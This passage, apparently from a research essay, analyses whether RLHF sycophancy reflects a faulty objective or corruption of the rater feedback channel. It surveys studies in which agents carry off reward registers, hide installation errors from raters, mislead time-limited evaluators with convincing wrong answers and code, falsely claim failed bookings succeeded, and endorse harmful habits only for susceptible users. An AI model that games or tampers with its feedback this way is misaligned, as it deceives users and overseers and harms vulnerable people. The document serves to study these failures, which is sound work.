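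REALab is a simulated 3D world built on this idea. The agent moves around collecting apples, and the simulator stores its reward in an unprotected "register", as the distance between two blocks along one axis. The agent can push or carry these blocks like any other object. Moving one block distorts the reading until the simulator next writes to the register, while moving the other also shifts every later reading. The blocks represent a person whose feedback can go wrong temporarily or permanently.

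In one task, small apples were worth one point each and a large apple behind a locked door was worth ten. An agent trained on the immediate reward ignored the apples, went straight to the registers and carried them off. An agent that learned by imitating demonstrations collected apples and left the registers alone. A third agent, which chose each action according to advice about its long-term value, also mostly collected apples, but it picked up a register whenever going for an apple had brought it close enough. These results support the view that tampering depends on the kind of feedback an agent learns from as well as on what it can reach. However, the registers are a very crude model of a person. The agents could complete the task without paying attention to them, and in some experiments the researchers had to adjust the distance to the registers because the agents otherwise did not discover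 that they could tamper.

Even in this simulated world, where the true reward is known, Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers from one that fails to keep its feedback working properly. For example, an agent might knock a block by accident while exploring. They recommend measuring feedback corruption and task performance, and comparing both with those of a baseline agent. This procedure is sensible, but researchers must still infer tampering from the corruption it measures.

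REALab's assumption that feedback is accurate also limits what it can contribute to the debate about sycophancy. A rater who preferred flattery before interacting with the model breaks that assumption, so the framework leaves out the cases that best fit the view that sycophancy is a fault in the objective.

### Where the reward function ends

A rating depends on what the rater thinks happened and on what they value. The notation that Everitt and colleagues use for tampering with inputs can express this:

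rating = R(O_t; Θ_t)

Here O_t is what the rater believes about the answer, including whether it is correct, and Θ_t is their standard for a good answer. A persuasive wrong answer gives the rater a false belief about it, which resembles tampering with the reward function's input. An answer that leads the rater to care less about accuracy, or more about being praised, changes the standard, which resembles tampering with the function itself. Agreeing with a mistake the rater already believed need not change either, since the false belief existed before the model wrote anything. Simple agreement therefore looks like gaming rather than tampering.

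This division works only if the reward function consists of the rater's standards alone. Nothing about the rater makes that the correct definition. A person's knowledge, attention and gullibility also help produce the rating, and a designer could reasonably include them in the function.

| What counts as the reward function | Persuading the rater of a false answer | Changing the rater's standards |
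|---|---|---|
| The rater's standards alone | Input tampering | Function tampering |
| The rater as they are when they begin each rating | Gaming at first, then function tampering if the belief affects later ratings | Gaming at first, then function tampering if the change affects later ratings |
| The reward model that learns from the rater | Feedback tampering | Feedback tampering |
| The rater and every way in which experience could change them | Gaming | Gaming |

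If the function is the whole rater at the moment they start reading, its input is the text of the answer, which reaches them intact. A rater who falls for a bad argument is then like a faulty program that gives a high score to the wrong input, and the model has exploited that fault. The function changes only if the rater keeps the false belief and uses it to score later answers.

If the reward model is treated as the function, the rater is outside it and supplies its training data, which is how most RLHF actually works. A rater who has been misled and a rater whose standards have been changed both supply misleading data, so the distinction between input and function no longer separates the two cases.

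Under the widest boundary, nothing counts as tampering. If the function includes every way a person could respond to months of conversation, then a model that gradually changes what someone wants has only found a sequence of inputs that scores well. Tampering disappeared from the gridworld in the same way, when the settings became part of the state. The mathematics allows this boundary, but it is a poor one for most purposes because it treats damage to the rater as part of the scoring.

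The 2019 version itself does not consistently separate input tampering from feedback tampering. Everitt and colleagues list the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object as input tampering, and the AI system that plants false memories of its own good work as feedback tampering. In both cases a person has a false belief about what happened. Everitt and colleagues seem to use different labels because they treat the person watching the hand as the reward function and the person with false memories as someone who trains one. In the real experiment with the hand, however, the raters' choices trained a reward model, so feedback tampering would have been at least as good a label.

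Kumar and colleagues argue that, for their purposes, it doesn't matter whether a function is changed or its output is corrupted, because the agent learns the same thing if the observed feedback is the same at each step. This is right about the agent, but the distinction matters for the rater. Someone who was misled about a single answer may correct the rating after seeing the evidence, whereas someone whose standards have changed could see the same evidence and keep the rating. The changed standards would also affect that person's ratings of other systems.

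### Likes and the robot hand

The 2019 version's examples of feedback tampering include a social network that optimises for reactions such as likes. Users visit hoping to find things they like, but the network gradually wears down their intellectual integrity until they like whatever it shows them. Everitt and colleagues mark this case as "possibly real", and the 2021 version still includes likes as an example of tampering.

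In the DeepMind post on specification gaming, published between the two versions, Krakovna and colleagues attribute the robot hand's behavior to inaccurate feedback and suggest that more feedback can correct such exploits. They discuss reward tampering later in the post, as a separate challenge. Everitt, Kumar and Krakovna worked on both the post and the 2021 paper, so the difference is not a dispute between rival groups.

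The difference is partly one of vocabulary. The 2019 paper treats gaming and tampering as alternatives, whereas the post uses "specification gaming" as a general term that includes tampering. The 2019 version also allows input tampering to count as a special case of reward gaming, since the agent exploits the reward function's inability to determine the true state. The hand example can therefore be classed as both gaming and tampering.

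The cases also differ in whether more feedback would help. The hand misled raters without changing their standards, and a view from another angle would have shown them that it was holding nothing. Feedback based on such views would correct the reward. In the social-media case, more feedback would make matters worse, because the user now sincerely likes the material and would keep saying so. This difference is the strongest reason to treat corruption of the feedback channel as a separate diagnosis.

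A reader of the post asked why tampering would still be a concern if designers could faithfully capture what people mean by a task. One of the authors replied that capturing the concept is part of designing a specification. In Krakovna and colleagues' view, the designers would still have to implement the reward on correct assumptions and stop the agent from interfering with it. These tasks are clearly separate when the reward is stored in software, but much less so when it comes from a rater, because the same person may both hold the concept of a good answer and apply it.

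How much algorithms change people is uncertain. Kumar and colleagues cite research showing that recommendations can significantly shift how much people say they enjoy films and jokes. But they note that most large experiments up to 2020 found that recommendation algorithms had only a mild influence on political polarisation, with effects in both directions. The example of a social network that substantially changes its users is therefore plausible, but this evidence doesn't establish that it happens.

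The GPT-4o update is also weak evidence that sycophancy comes from corruption of the feedback channel. Test users rated the model well, but they could have done so without it changing their tastes. Signs of tampering would include users rating the same answers differently after using the model for a while, and OpenAI reports no such comparison in its accounts of the update.

For training to strengthen a behaviour through its influence on a rater, that influence must also affect the reward, which it could not do in InstructGPT's final training. Kumar and colleagues accept that an agent has few or no opportunities to tamper when it learns entirely from feedback collected beforehand. But they expect real systems to alternate between collecting data, learning and acting, which lets influence in one round affect the reward in the next.

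### When influence is improper

The main objection to the channel reading is that every answer affects the person who reads it. A clear explanation changes a rater's beliefs and may also change their standards, since someone who has seen a problem solved well is less likely to accept a sloppy solution. If all influence on raters were corruption, teaching them something would be corruption too. The channel reading is therefore incomplete without some account of which influences are improper.

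Designers can't avoid the problem by keeping the task away from the rater, as they might with a robot that moves boxes. Kumar and colleagues point out that accidental tampering is harder to avoid when the task requires talking to the supervisor. Krakovna and colleagues concede that their traffic example has no clear line between satisfying users' preferences and influencing them.

In the 2019 version, Everitt and colleagues regard deceit as a natural case of reward tampering. To separate an agent's tampering from accidents and from the user's deliberate corrections, they suggest looking at what started a change in the objective and whom it benefits. This test leaves the hardest cases open, because a model that teaches well also starts a change in the rater and may earn higher ratings from it.

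Kumar and colleagues use a different standard. In their example of a personal assistant, the true reward is the user's satisfaction according to "their idealized preferences prior to any manipulation". Corruption is then any difference between the preferences the user reports and the idealised ones. This works well for the social network, because its users would presumably not have chosen beforehand to have their judgment worn down. But the definition relies on the idea of manipulation, which it was supposed to explain. It also depends on how far the preferences are idealised. If the ideal user knows more than the real one, biases that the rater had before using the model also count as corruption, and the channel reading begins to include faults that the objective reading places in the objective.

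The conditions in the 2021 version offer a more practical answer. Designers could specify that a rating reflects the intended reward only if the rater had the relevant evidence, had enough time and was free from pressure. An influence would be improper if it broke one of those conditions. This approach doesn't need a general definition of manipulation, but it works only if the designers specify good conditions, or any at all. If a company accepted every thumbs-up as valid, most tampering would not count as improper under this test.

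The expert and the fool suggest another test, whether an influence makes feedback more or less informative about what the user wants. The expert's answer depends on the user's wishes, but an agent that understood the fool would learn nothing from the fool's answer, because it is the same in every case. Everitt and colleagues base one of their design remedies on this idea.

To see how the test would apply to raters, suppose that a rater approves of 80 percent of correct answers and 40 percent of incorrect ones. After a period of flattery, they approve of 95 and 90 percent. If half the answers are correct, overall approval has risen from 60 percent to 92.5 percent, but approval now barely distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones. Teaching the same rater to check claims might instead change the original figures to 90 and 10 percent. Their ratings would become much more informative,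 but overall approval would fall to 50 percent. A model trained only to raise approval would gain from flattering this rater, and would lose from teaching them unless it also made fewer mistakes.

I find no better test than this among the proposals for cases in which the rater's aim stays the same.

Treating influence as corruption of the feedback channel fails when what the rater wants changes. Someone who joined a social network for serious news and now prefers celebrity gossip may give ratings that perfectly reflect their present tastes. If we judged the network by those tastes, we would approve any manipulation that succeeded in changing them, but if we used the original tastes, we would count even a new love of opera as damage.

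*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines this problem using a version of the Markov decision process in which preferences can change and the AI system can influence them. It argues that methods which assume fixed preferences can reward influence that users may not want. It also finds that eight ways of defining alignment when preferences change all either tend to allow undesirable influence or are too cautious about risk. A better definition may exist, but until someone finds one, calling a change in a person's wants tampering requires a judgment about which of their wants should count, and the person's ratings cannot settle that.

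## Experiments in which models mislead or steer their raters

Changing what a person wants is the hardest kind of influence to study, and the main experiments are about smaller effects. A model can take advantage of what its raters cannot see, convince them of something false, or affect what they do next. In each case, the model may have exploited a weakness the raters already had, which fits a fault in the objective, or changed the raters, which fits a fault in the feedback channel.

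### Raters who see only part of what happened

A chatbot may read web pages or run software in the background while its user sees only the reply. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a theoretical paper that Leon Lang, Davis Foote and colleagues published in February 2024, examines what RLHF does in such cases. It models a policy with full information and a rater with only partial observations. The rater uses those observations to estimate how likely each possible course of events is, then judges the output by its expected value. Ordinary RLHF treats that judgment as if the rater had seen everything.

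Training therefore favours whatever looks best to the rater. The paper measures the gap between appearance and reality with two quantities. Overestimation error is the amount by which an outcome looks better than it is, and underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse. Each is zero when the error runs the other way. Two failures follow, both defined by comparison with a reference policy:

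- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher average overestimation error and also looks better to the rater.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower average underestimation error but is worth less in reality.

Overjustification is the less intuitive of the two, because giving a rater more information is usually good. In the paper's example, a doctoral student has one hour a week with an advisor and spends all of it going through last week's work. The advisor learns more about that work, but the two of them have no time left to plan what comes next.

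The central theorem covers cases in which the same events always produce the same observations. Suppose that RLHF settles on a policy that looks best but isn't, and that the policy which really is best doesn't look it. Compared with the best policy, the trained one must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is short. For any policy,

apparent value − true value = average overestimation − average underestimation

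The trained policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best policy, so the left side is larger for the trained policy. The right side must be larger too, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to decide whether to install CUDA, a package for running computations on graphics cards. It can skip the installation, install CUDA normally, or install it with a command that hides error messages. The rater sees only a log. A successful installation produces the same log with either method. But if the installation fails with its error messages hidden, the log contains nothing about CUDA, just as it would if the agent had skipped the step.

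Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 points, skipping it 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6, and that installation succeeds half the time. A rater who sees nothing about CUDA in the log thinks a hidden failure and a skipped installation are equally likely, and so values the blank log at −3.

| Strategy | True value | Value as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the installation | 0 | −3 |
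| Install and show errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 2 | 3.5 |

RLHF would teach the agent to hide errors. The rater would overestimate each hidden failure by 3 points, or 1.5 points per attempt on average, which makes this a case of deceptive inflation.

A more suspicious rater causes a different problem. Suppose that installation succeeds only 10 percent of the time and that the rater is 90 percent sure a blank log means a hidden failure. Skipping the installation is the best choice, with a true value of 0, but it leaves a blank log, which the rater values at −5.4. Installing with errors visible is worth only −3.5, yet it looks better to the rater than either alternative. The agent therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, which is called overjustification. These payoffs are illustrative, but they lead to the same choices and errors that *When Your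 AIs Deceive You* reports from simulated training in the same two settings.

In both cases, the agent exploits a weakness without changing the rater. The mathematical model assumes that raters have fixed preferences and carry nothing over from one rating to the next. But hiding an error removes evidence that a normal installation would have left in the log, much as the robot hand blocked the view of the object. The hiding therefore fits the description of a feedback-channel fault fairly well, even though the incentive comes from a reward based on appearances. Neither definition mentions intent, so a policy can show deceptive inflation without having deception as a goal.

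Real raters can learn, which might limit the problem. If an agent hid its errors every time, a blank log would always mean a failed installation. A rater who knew this would value the log at −6 and prefer a visible failure. The paper shows more generally that raters who knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it would judge it correctly on average, but describes this condition as unrealistic.

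The researchers also gave the training algorithm information about what the rater could see and how the rater interpreted it. They tested this version in four settings where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy. It chose the right one in three, although the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck. It failed in the first CUDA setting above, where a successful installation looks the same with or without the hiding command, so collecting more ratings from the same view would not show whether the rater would value the two differently.

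### Raters who accept a wrong answer

Even raters who have all the evidence may lack the time or skill to use it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (September 2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether ordinary training leads models to exploit this. The study involved about 150 hours of human evaluation.

In the question-answering task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 native English speakers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, and gave them three minutes to read the model's argument, consult the passage and decide which answer was right. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program to solve a problem, and ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge whether it was correct. They could run the program on their own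 test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

Wen and colleagues could check the evaluators against a reliable standard. For the passages, groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, had already agreed on the right answers. A program counted as correct if it passed every official test for its problem, an average of 34 tests. For each task, the evaluators judged answers to 250 questions, written by versions of the model from before and after RLHF. They didn't know which version they were judging, and no one saw the same question twice.

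The researchers trained models with about 7 billion parameters on three rewards. Two were reward models for question answering, one based on people's evaluations of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the researchers had too few human evaluations to train a reward model. A pilot study had found that people usually checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests. This reward correlated more strongly with the evaluators' judgments (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49).

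RLHF barely improved correctness in any of the three cases, but it made people approve the outputs more often.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
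| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in question difficulty cannot explain the increase. With the task-specific reward, evaluators choosing between two answers did worse than chance.

Error rates rose for 71 percent of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76 percent with the general one and 90 percent in programming, so a few gullible evaluators do not explain the results either. Evaluators also did not put in less effort. In question answering, they used the full three minutes for both versions of the model. In programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for it.

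After training, the models' outputs were harder to judge. Both versions of the question-answering model made up evidence, but the untrained one's was often irrelevant or contradicted its own answer. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and their mistakes were harder to spot. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, with fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators looked for first. Some of its programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but failed most of the official ones. In one case, evaluators found the mistake in the untrained model's program, which passed 58.3 percent of the official tests, but accepted the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8 percent.

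In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the same participants judged outputs from the RLHF-trained model less accurately than outputs from the model before RLHF. Wen and colleagues say that RLHF weakens people's ability to evaluate, but the experiment does not show that anyone became a worse judge. Participants came away with false beliefs about particular answers, and the study did not test whether those beliefs lasted or affected later ratings. The evidence therefore points more to exploited weaknesses, such as limited time and simple checking habits, than to a change in the raters.

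A comparison run more directly supports the view that the fault lies in the objective. The researchers retrained the models with an accurate reward, given to the question-answering model only for choosing the right answer and to the programming model only for passing all the official tests. Evaluators then judged outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Wrong outputs misled people far less often than after training on the flawed rewards.

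The comparison is stronger for programming than for question answering. In question answering, the accurate reward did not depend on the argument, so training gave no reward for making it convincing. The arguments were generally unconvincing, and many evaluators chose "unsure". The result therefore does not show that a model could learn to argue well without also learning to mislead. In programming, the accurate reward still scored the whole output. Evaluators became more confident, and their confidence was a better guide to whether the program was right.

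A fault in the feedback channel explains little in this experiment. The evaluators judged the models only after training had finished, so misleading them could not have increased the reward. The programming reward did not involve a person. The model learned to get past a weak check, and people who relied on similar checks had the same weakness. The results also give little support to goal misgeneralization, since correct rewards removed most of the problem, but they cannot rule out that a model trained on the flawed rewards had learned to pursue approval.

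The team also tried to detect wrong programs from the RLHF-trained model's internal activity, but their detector did little better than guessing. A similar detector had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger. This suggests that detectors should also be tested on models that were not built to deceive. The result does not show whether the RLHF-trained model had any internal sign that its programs were wrong.

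### Susceptible users and changed choices

A model that talks to its own raters can learn about them during the conversation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (released in November 2024 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what happens when training rewards a model for pleasing such raters.

A language model simulated each user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs-down. They trained on both groups, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process. The model they trained, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all the settings at the start.

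| Setting | The simulated user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Strongly wanted approval for a harmful habit | Endorse the habit |
| Booking help | Wanted a reservation, but the booking software failed | Claim success, discourage the booking or ignore the failure |
| Advice on an action | Was unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
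| Political questions | Held a strong political opinion | Agree with it, however extreme |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. The team later found similar effects in three of Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

The booking setting repeats the problem of the hidden CUDA error, because users could not see that the software had failed. In the therapy-style and political settings, the model exploited users' existing liking for agreement. The advice setting goes further, because the model's reply affected what users did. Those who took the harmful action then had a good experience, which could lead them to give higher ratings later in the conversation. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic.

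It is also unrealistic to assume that every user would reward harmful advice, so the researchers divided users in the therapy-style setting into two groups. Susceptible users had profiles suggesting that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and they rewarded the model for endorsing their habits. The other users had profiles suggesting independence and rewarded appropriate advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while responding appropriately to nearly everyone else.

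A profile that describes someone as gullible gives the model an obvious clue, so the researchers removed it. In one version, the groups' profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to use that instead. In another, both groups began with identical messages, and the model had to work out from a two-turn conversation which kind of user it was talking to. It made more mistakes, but 75 percent of its conversations with susceptible users were harmful, compared with 20 percent of those with other users.

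Such selective behaviour is hard to find with general tests. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on existing benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language. Scores often changed little, even after training in which every user was susceptible. When only 2 percent were susceptible, the scores were no different from the original model's. The benchmarks did not include the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour. Developers with access to the training conversations could search those instead, and an AI judge could recognise most of the blatant cases. It was less reliable with the booking and advice conversations, where the harmful behaviour was subtler.

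The team tried to prevent the behaviour by mixing examples from two safety datasets into the training data. This had little effect in the therapy-style setting, even when the examples made up 75 percent of the data. The examples did improve the benchmark scores, making the model look safer than it was.

The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. They tried giving it a general instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles and a five-point harm scale. In another version, they kept the harmful conversations but used them as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead, for example by raising doubts about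 their travel plans. Users would probably discover a false confirmation eventually, but they might never learn why the chatbot had discouraged a trip.

Filtering failed for different reasons in different settings. In the booking and advice settings, the judge missed many subtle cases. In the therapy-style and political settings, it removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned to behave badly from the borderline conversations that remained. A filter that catches clear violations may therefore leave the incentive in place and change only the form of the behaviour.

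Another test bears on whether the model was pursuing approval. Williams and colleagues asked a model trained with users of whom 10 percent were susceptible to write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes while planning to mislead them, and rarely gave an openly harmful reason. They call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", by analogy with people who find reasons for what they already want to do. The researchers caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model actually reaches its answer, so it is weak evidence about the model's goals in either direction.

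The greatest uncertainty is how far the results apply to real users. Williams and colleagues did not test any, because repeatedly deploying and retraining a model would have been expensive and some of the settings raised ethical concerns. They argue that the 2 percent result makes it less important how realistic the average user is, since some minority of real people probably does reward harmful replies. This is a reasonable argument for taking the risk seriously, but it doesn't show how often a commercial system would learn the behaviour or how well it would identify those people.

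Later evidence from real users is relevant but less specific. The results of Meta's 2025 test of training on heart reactions and of the GPT-4o update that year are mostly averages over large groups, which can easily miss harm to a small minority. The 2026 tests of user profiles by Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that newer models also vary how much they agree depending on the user, though those users were artificial too and the tests involved no further training.

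### Feedback gaming or feedback tampering

All four settings could fit Everitt and colleagues' description of feedback tampering. Williams and colleagues discuss this in an appendix but decide against the term, reserving "tampering" for deeper and more lasting effects, such as a change in someone's preferences or values. They prefer "feedback gaming" for their own results, which means getting good ratings by exploiting faults the rater already has. They class it as a kind of reward gaming, just as feedback tampering is a kind of reward tampering.

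Their choice fits the booking setting well. The users wanted a reservation throughout and gave good ratings because they believed they had one. They would presumably have withdrawn those ratings if they had found out about the error. The choice also fits the political and therapy-style settings, where the simulated users were ready to reward agreement before the model replied.

The advice setting is less clear. Users began undecided, and the model's reply changed what they did and how they felt afterwards, which raised their later ratings. "Gaming" is still a defensible label because the users' standards stayed the same, but the model did more than find users who already wanted to take the harmful action.

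The simulation also supports the label. Conversations in the main experiments lasted only one or two turns, and the model that played the users did not learn from them. A simulated user could not gradually come to depend on the chatbot or bring lower standards to a conversation the following month. The experiment therefore could not produce the lasting changes for which the researchers reserve the word "tampering", and it gives no evidence about whether real people would change under similar treatment.

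The appendix also concedes that the same behaviour could count mathematically as a change to the user's reward function. If that function includes the user's beliefs and mood as well as their standards, a false booking confirmation changes it.

Even with a fixed definition of the reward function, there is no sharp boundary between gaming and tampering. A false belief can last for years, much longer than a change in what someone likes, which can fade within a day. Williams and colleagues do not say how deep or lasting an effect must be before it counts as tampering.

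### When the person's wants change

The wider definition of a reward function comes from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a theoretical paper published in May 2024. Micah Carroll, also a lead author of the experiments with simulated users, wrote it with other colleagues. The paper's examples are small mathematical models built to show what can go wrong.

The paper adds a "cognitive state", θ, to the Markov decision process. θ covers anything that affects how a person evaluates events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. An AI system's action can change θ as well as the outside world. The same person can then score the same event differently at different times, so designers have to decide which version of the person should score it.

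In the main example, an AI system can either show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob or do nothing. Bob initially dislikes them and would score an exposure −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further exposure +100. Suppose that doing nothing always scores zero and that the system shows him conspiracy theories ten times in a row.

| Whose judgment counts | Score for ten exposures | Preferred action |
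|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each moment | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 | Show the material |
| Bob as he is at the end | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | Show the material |
| Bob as he was at the start | 10 × −100 = −1,000 | Do nothing |

Under the first rule, the influence produces a net loss of 100 points after one exposure, breaks even after two and produces a net gain after three. Under the second, it produces a net gain after just one exposure, because Bob's original objection no longer counts.

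Using the original Bob's judgment also causes problems. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, the system would keep him one and reverse any change of mind. It could also lead someone away from the preferences it was meant to serve. In another of the paper's examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, even though he would by then score every further step −10.

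The paper defines a policy as influencing a person if their cognitive states would be likely to develop differently under it than if the system did nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal under that objective has such an effect. This definition is precise and doesn't assume that influence is bad, but it depends on what counts as inaction, which is hard to specify for a chatbot whose user has asked a question.

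The researchers regard standard RLHF as closest to the second rule, because raters judge an output after it has affected them. A model can therefore gain from flattery, an authoritative manner or withholding information, which is how they interpret sycophancy. The comparison is helpful, but looser than the mathematics suggests. The researchers also list RLHF among methods that consider only the next step, and say that one form of reward modelling resembles using a person's original preferences. Which description applies depends on the details of the training. For example, the second rule fits InstructGPT poorly because its raters had finished rating before the final training began.

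Another proposed remedy is to limit how far ahead a system plans. A system that considers only one step cannot learn a strategy for changing someone over ten steps, and has no reason to accept a loss now for easier approval later. The paper analyzes a simple case in which a person has two possible cognitive states and a change between them cannot be undone. It proves that if the system can earn a higher average reward from the changed person, influencing them becomes optimal once the system plans far enough ahead.

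But short planning horizons can also encourage influence. Clickbait gets attention immediately and damages a user's trust later, so a system that ignores the future has no incentive to avoid it. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, models learned harmful behaviour over just one or two turns. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and did not produce significantly more harm. That result is weak evidence about whether longer planning is safe, since a better training method might have found strategies that theirs did not.

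The paper compares eight objectives. They differ in which of a person's possible judgments they count and in how they limit the system's influence.

| Objective | What the system tries to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Satisfy the person as they are at each moment | Can make people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Satisfy the person as they are at the end | Ignores any earlier objections |
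| Initial reward | Satisfy the person as they were at the start | Can prevent a change of mind |
| Natural shifts | Satisfy the preferences they would have had without the system | Cannot count improvements the system makes possible |
| Constrained real-time reward | Satisfy the current person without influencing them | May allow little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | Satisfy the person at the next step only | Allows influence that pays immediately |
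| Privileged reward | Satisfy one chosen set of preferences | Someone has to choose the set |
| Unambiguous benefit | Do at least as well as inaction by every version of the person's standards | May allow only inaction |

The researchers proposed the last objective, ParetoUD, to permit influence that everyone concerned would welcome. Every version of a person that could result from the system's actions must consider its policy at least as good as inaction. Among the policies that meet this condition, the system must choose one that cannot be improved for any version without making it worse for another. In Bob's case, only inaction meets the condition, because his original self objects to every exposure.

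This caution is a problem for some useful systems, because their purpose is to influence people. People use a tutor or a therapy chatbot partly to change how they think. A student who dislikes mathematics might object at first to lessons they would later be glad they took, and the strict rule would then forbid those lessons. The researchers suggest that developers reconsider whether to build the system at all if no action passes the test.

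## How assumptions about raters decide the category

Whether those mathematics lessons count as help depends on whether the designers adopt the student's judgment from before the lessons or from afterwards. Flattery raises a similar question even when nobody's wants change, because the intended reward depends on which of several things the designers could want from a rating. Until they choose, no one can say whether a high rating for flattery is a mistake, or what kind.

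### Three standards for a rating

The philosophical paper *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes several things developers might align an AI system with. Three of them can be adapted into standards for judging a rating.

The ratings standard accepts ratings as people give them. It resembles alignment with revealed preferences, the preferences a person's behaviour shows. Evidence of these preferences is easy to collect, and economists have long experience with it. But people sometimes choose things that harm them, or want things at other people's expense. They also adapt to their circumstances. The paper cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have known mostly misfortune may learn to expect very little. Similarly, someone used to poor answers might give a mediocre one top marks.

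The informed-rater standard is the rating people would give if they had the relevant facts, had the skill to use them, and had not been influenced by the model. To apply it, someone has to correct the ratings people actually gave and decide which corrections are legitimate. The standard also does not correct people's ultimate aims. As *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* points out, following David Hume, a rational and fully informed person could still want something harmful.

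The interests standard is what is good for the people the system serves, including their health, education, autonomy and relationships. Nobody can infer these directly from a rating, and philosophers disagree about what belongs on the list. The raters may not be the people served, since paid annotators usually judge answers to someone else's question.

The next table applies these standards to four ways raters are fallible. "Objective" means the reward scores the wrong thing, and "channel" means the model has corrupted the feedback. The table assumes that the reward model predicts ratings accurately. An asterisk marks a cell where two verdicts are defensible.

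| Standard | Preference for agreement | Missing information | Lack of skill | Changed wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings as given | No fault | No fault | No fault | No fault or channel* |
| Informed, uninfluenced ratings | Objective or no fault* | Objective or channel* | Objective | Channel |
| Interests of the people served | Objective | Objective or channel* | Objective | Objective or channel* |

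Under the ratings standard, a high rating is a success whatever produced it. If someone enjoys agreement, misses a hidden error or can't follow a proof, their rating still counts in full. By this measure, the models that misled evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiments had improved. Few developers would accept this standard for software, though it may be reasonable for jokes or bedtime stories. The standard becomes unclear when a model changes what users want, because it doesn't specify whether earlier or later ratings count. If current ratings always count, nothing has gone wrong, but if the developers meant ratings based on what users originally wanted, the model has corrupted the later ones.

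Under the informed-rater standard, whether a preference for agreement is a fault in the objective depends on why the rater has it. A rater may prefer an agreeing answer because they think it is true. Learning that it is false would change their rating, so the objective is at fault. Another rater may simply enjoy agreement and would give the same rating even after learning that they were wrong, in which case the objective is not at fault by this standard. One could reply that anyone who really took in the facts would stop enjoying the agreement, but that adds a claim about what people ought to want.

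The verdict also depends on why the rater lacks information. If the rater could never have seen the evidence, the developers chose a poor measure. But when the policy hides evidence, as in the robot hand and installation error cases, one can fairly blame either the developers' choice of what the rater sees or the policy's interference with it. The same disagreement arises under the interests standard.

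Cases where the rater lacks skill are simpler to classify. The rater sees the whole output, but a more capable rater would have given it a lower score. The fault is in the objective, because the developers used the judgment of someone who could not assess the work. When the model changes what the rater wants, the fault is in the feedback channel under the informed-rater standard, because that standard excludes the model's influence by definition. But by the same standard, a tutor whose student comes to enjoy mathematics is also at fault.

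The interests standard avoids that result, since a change that is good for the student is not a fault. A harmful change can support either diagnosis. The developers may have been wrong to reward satisfaction in the first place, or satisfaction may have been a good guide to welfare until the model altered the user. If raters prefer agreement, the fault is easier to classify, because their ratings measure pleasure rather than the benefit the developers wanted. One exception is a grieving person, who may need comfort more than correction. An answer that comforts them is not sycophantic by this standard.

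The table omits the goal reading because that reading depends on what the model learned. But goal misgeneralization requires correct rewards in training, so a developer can diagnose it only where the ratings are correct by the chosen standard.

### A model of raters who make random mistakes

Reward learning needs some assumption about how a rater's choices relate to what the rater values. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, in which people tend to choose better options but sometimes slip:

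P(choosing A) = e^(k × r(A)) / (the sum of e^(k × r) over all the options)

Here r is an option's value to the rater, and k measures how reliably the rater picks the better option. Many papers write k as β, but this differs from the β that measures the strength of training. With two options, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model with the difference in scores multiplied by k. Suppose a rater values a correction one point more than an agreeable answer. They choose the correction half the time if k is 0, 73 percent of the time if k is 1, and 99 percent of the time if k is 5.

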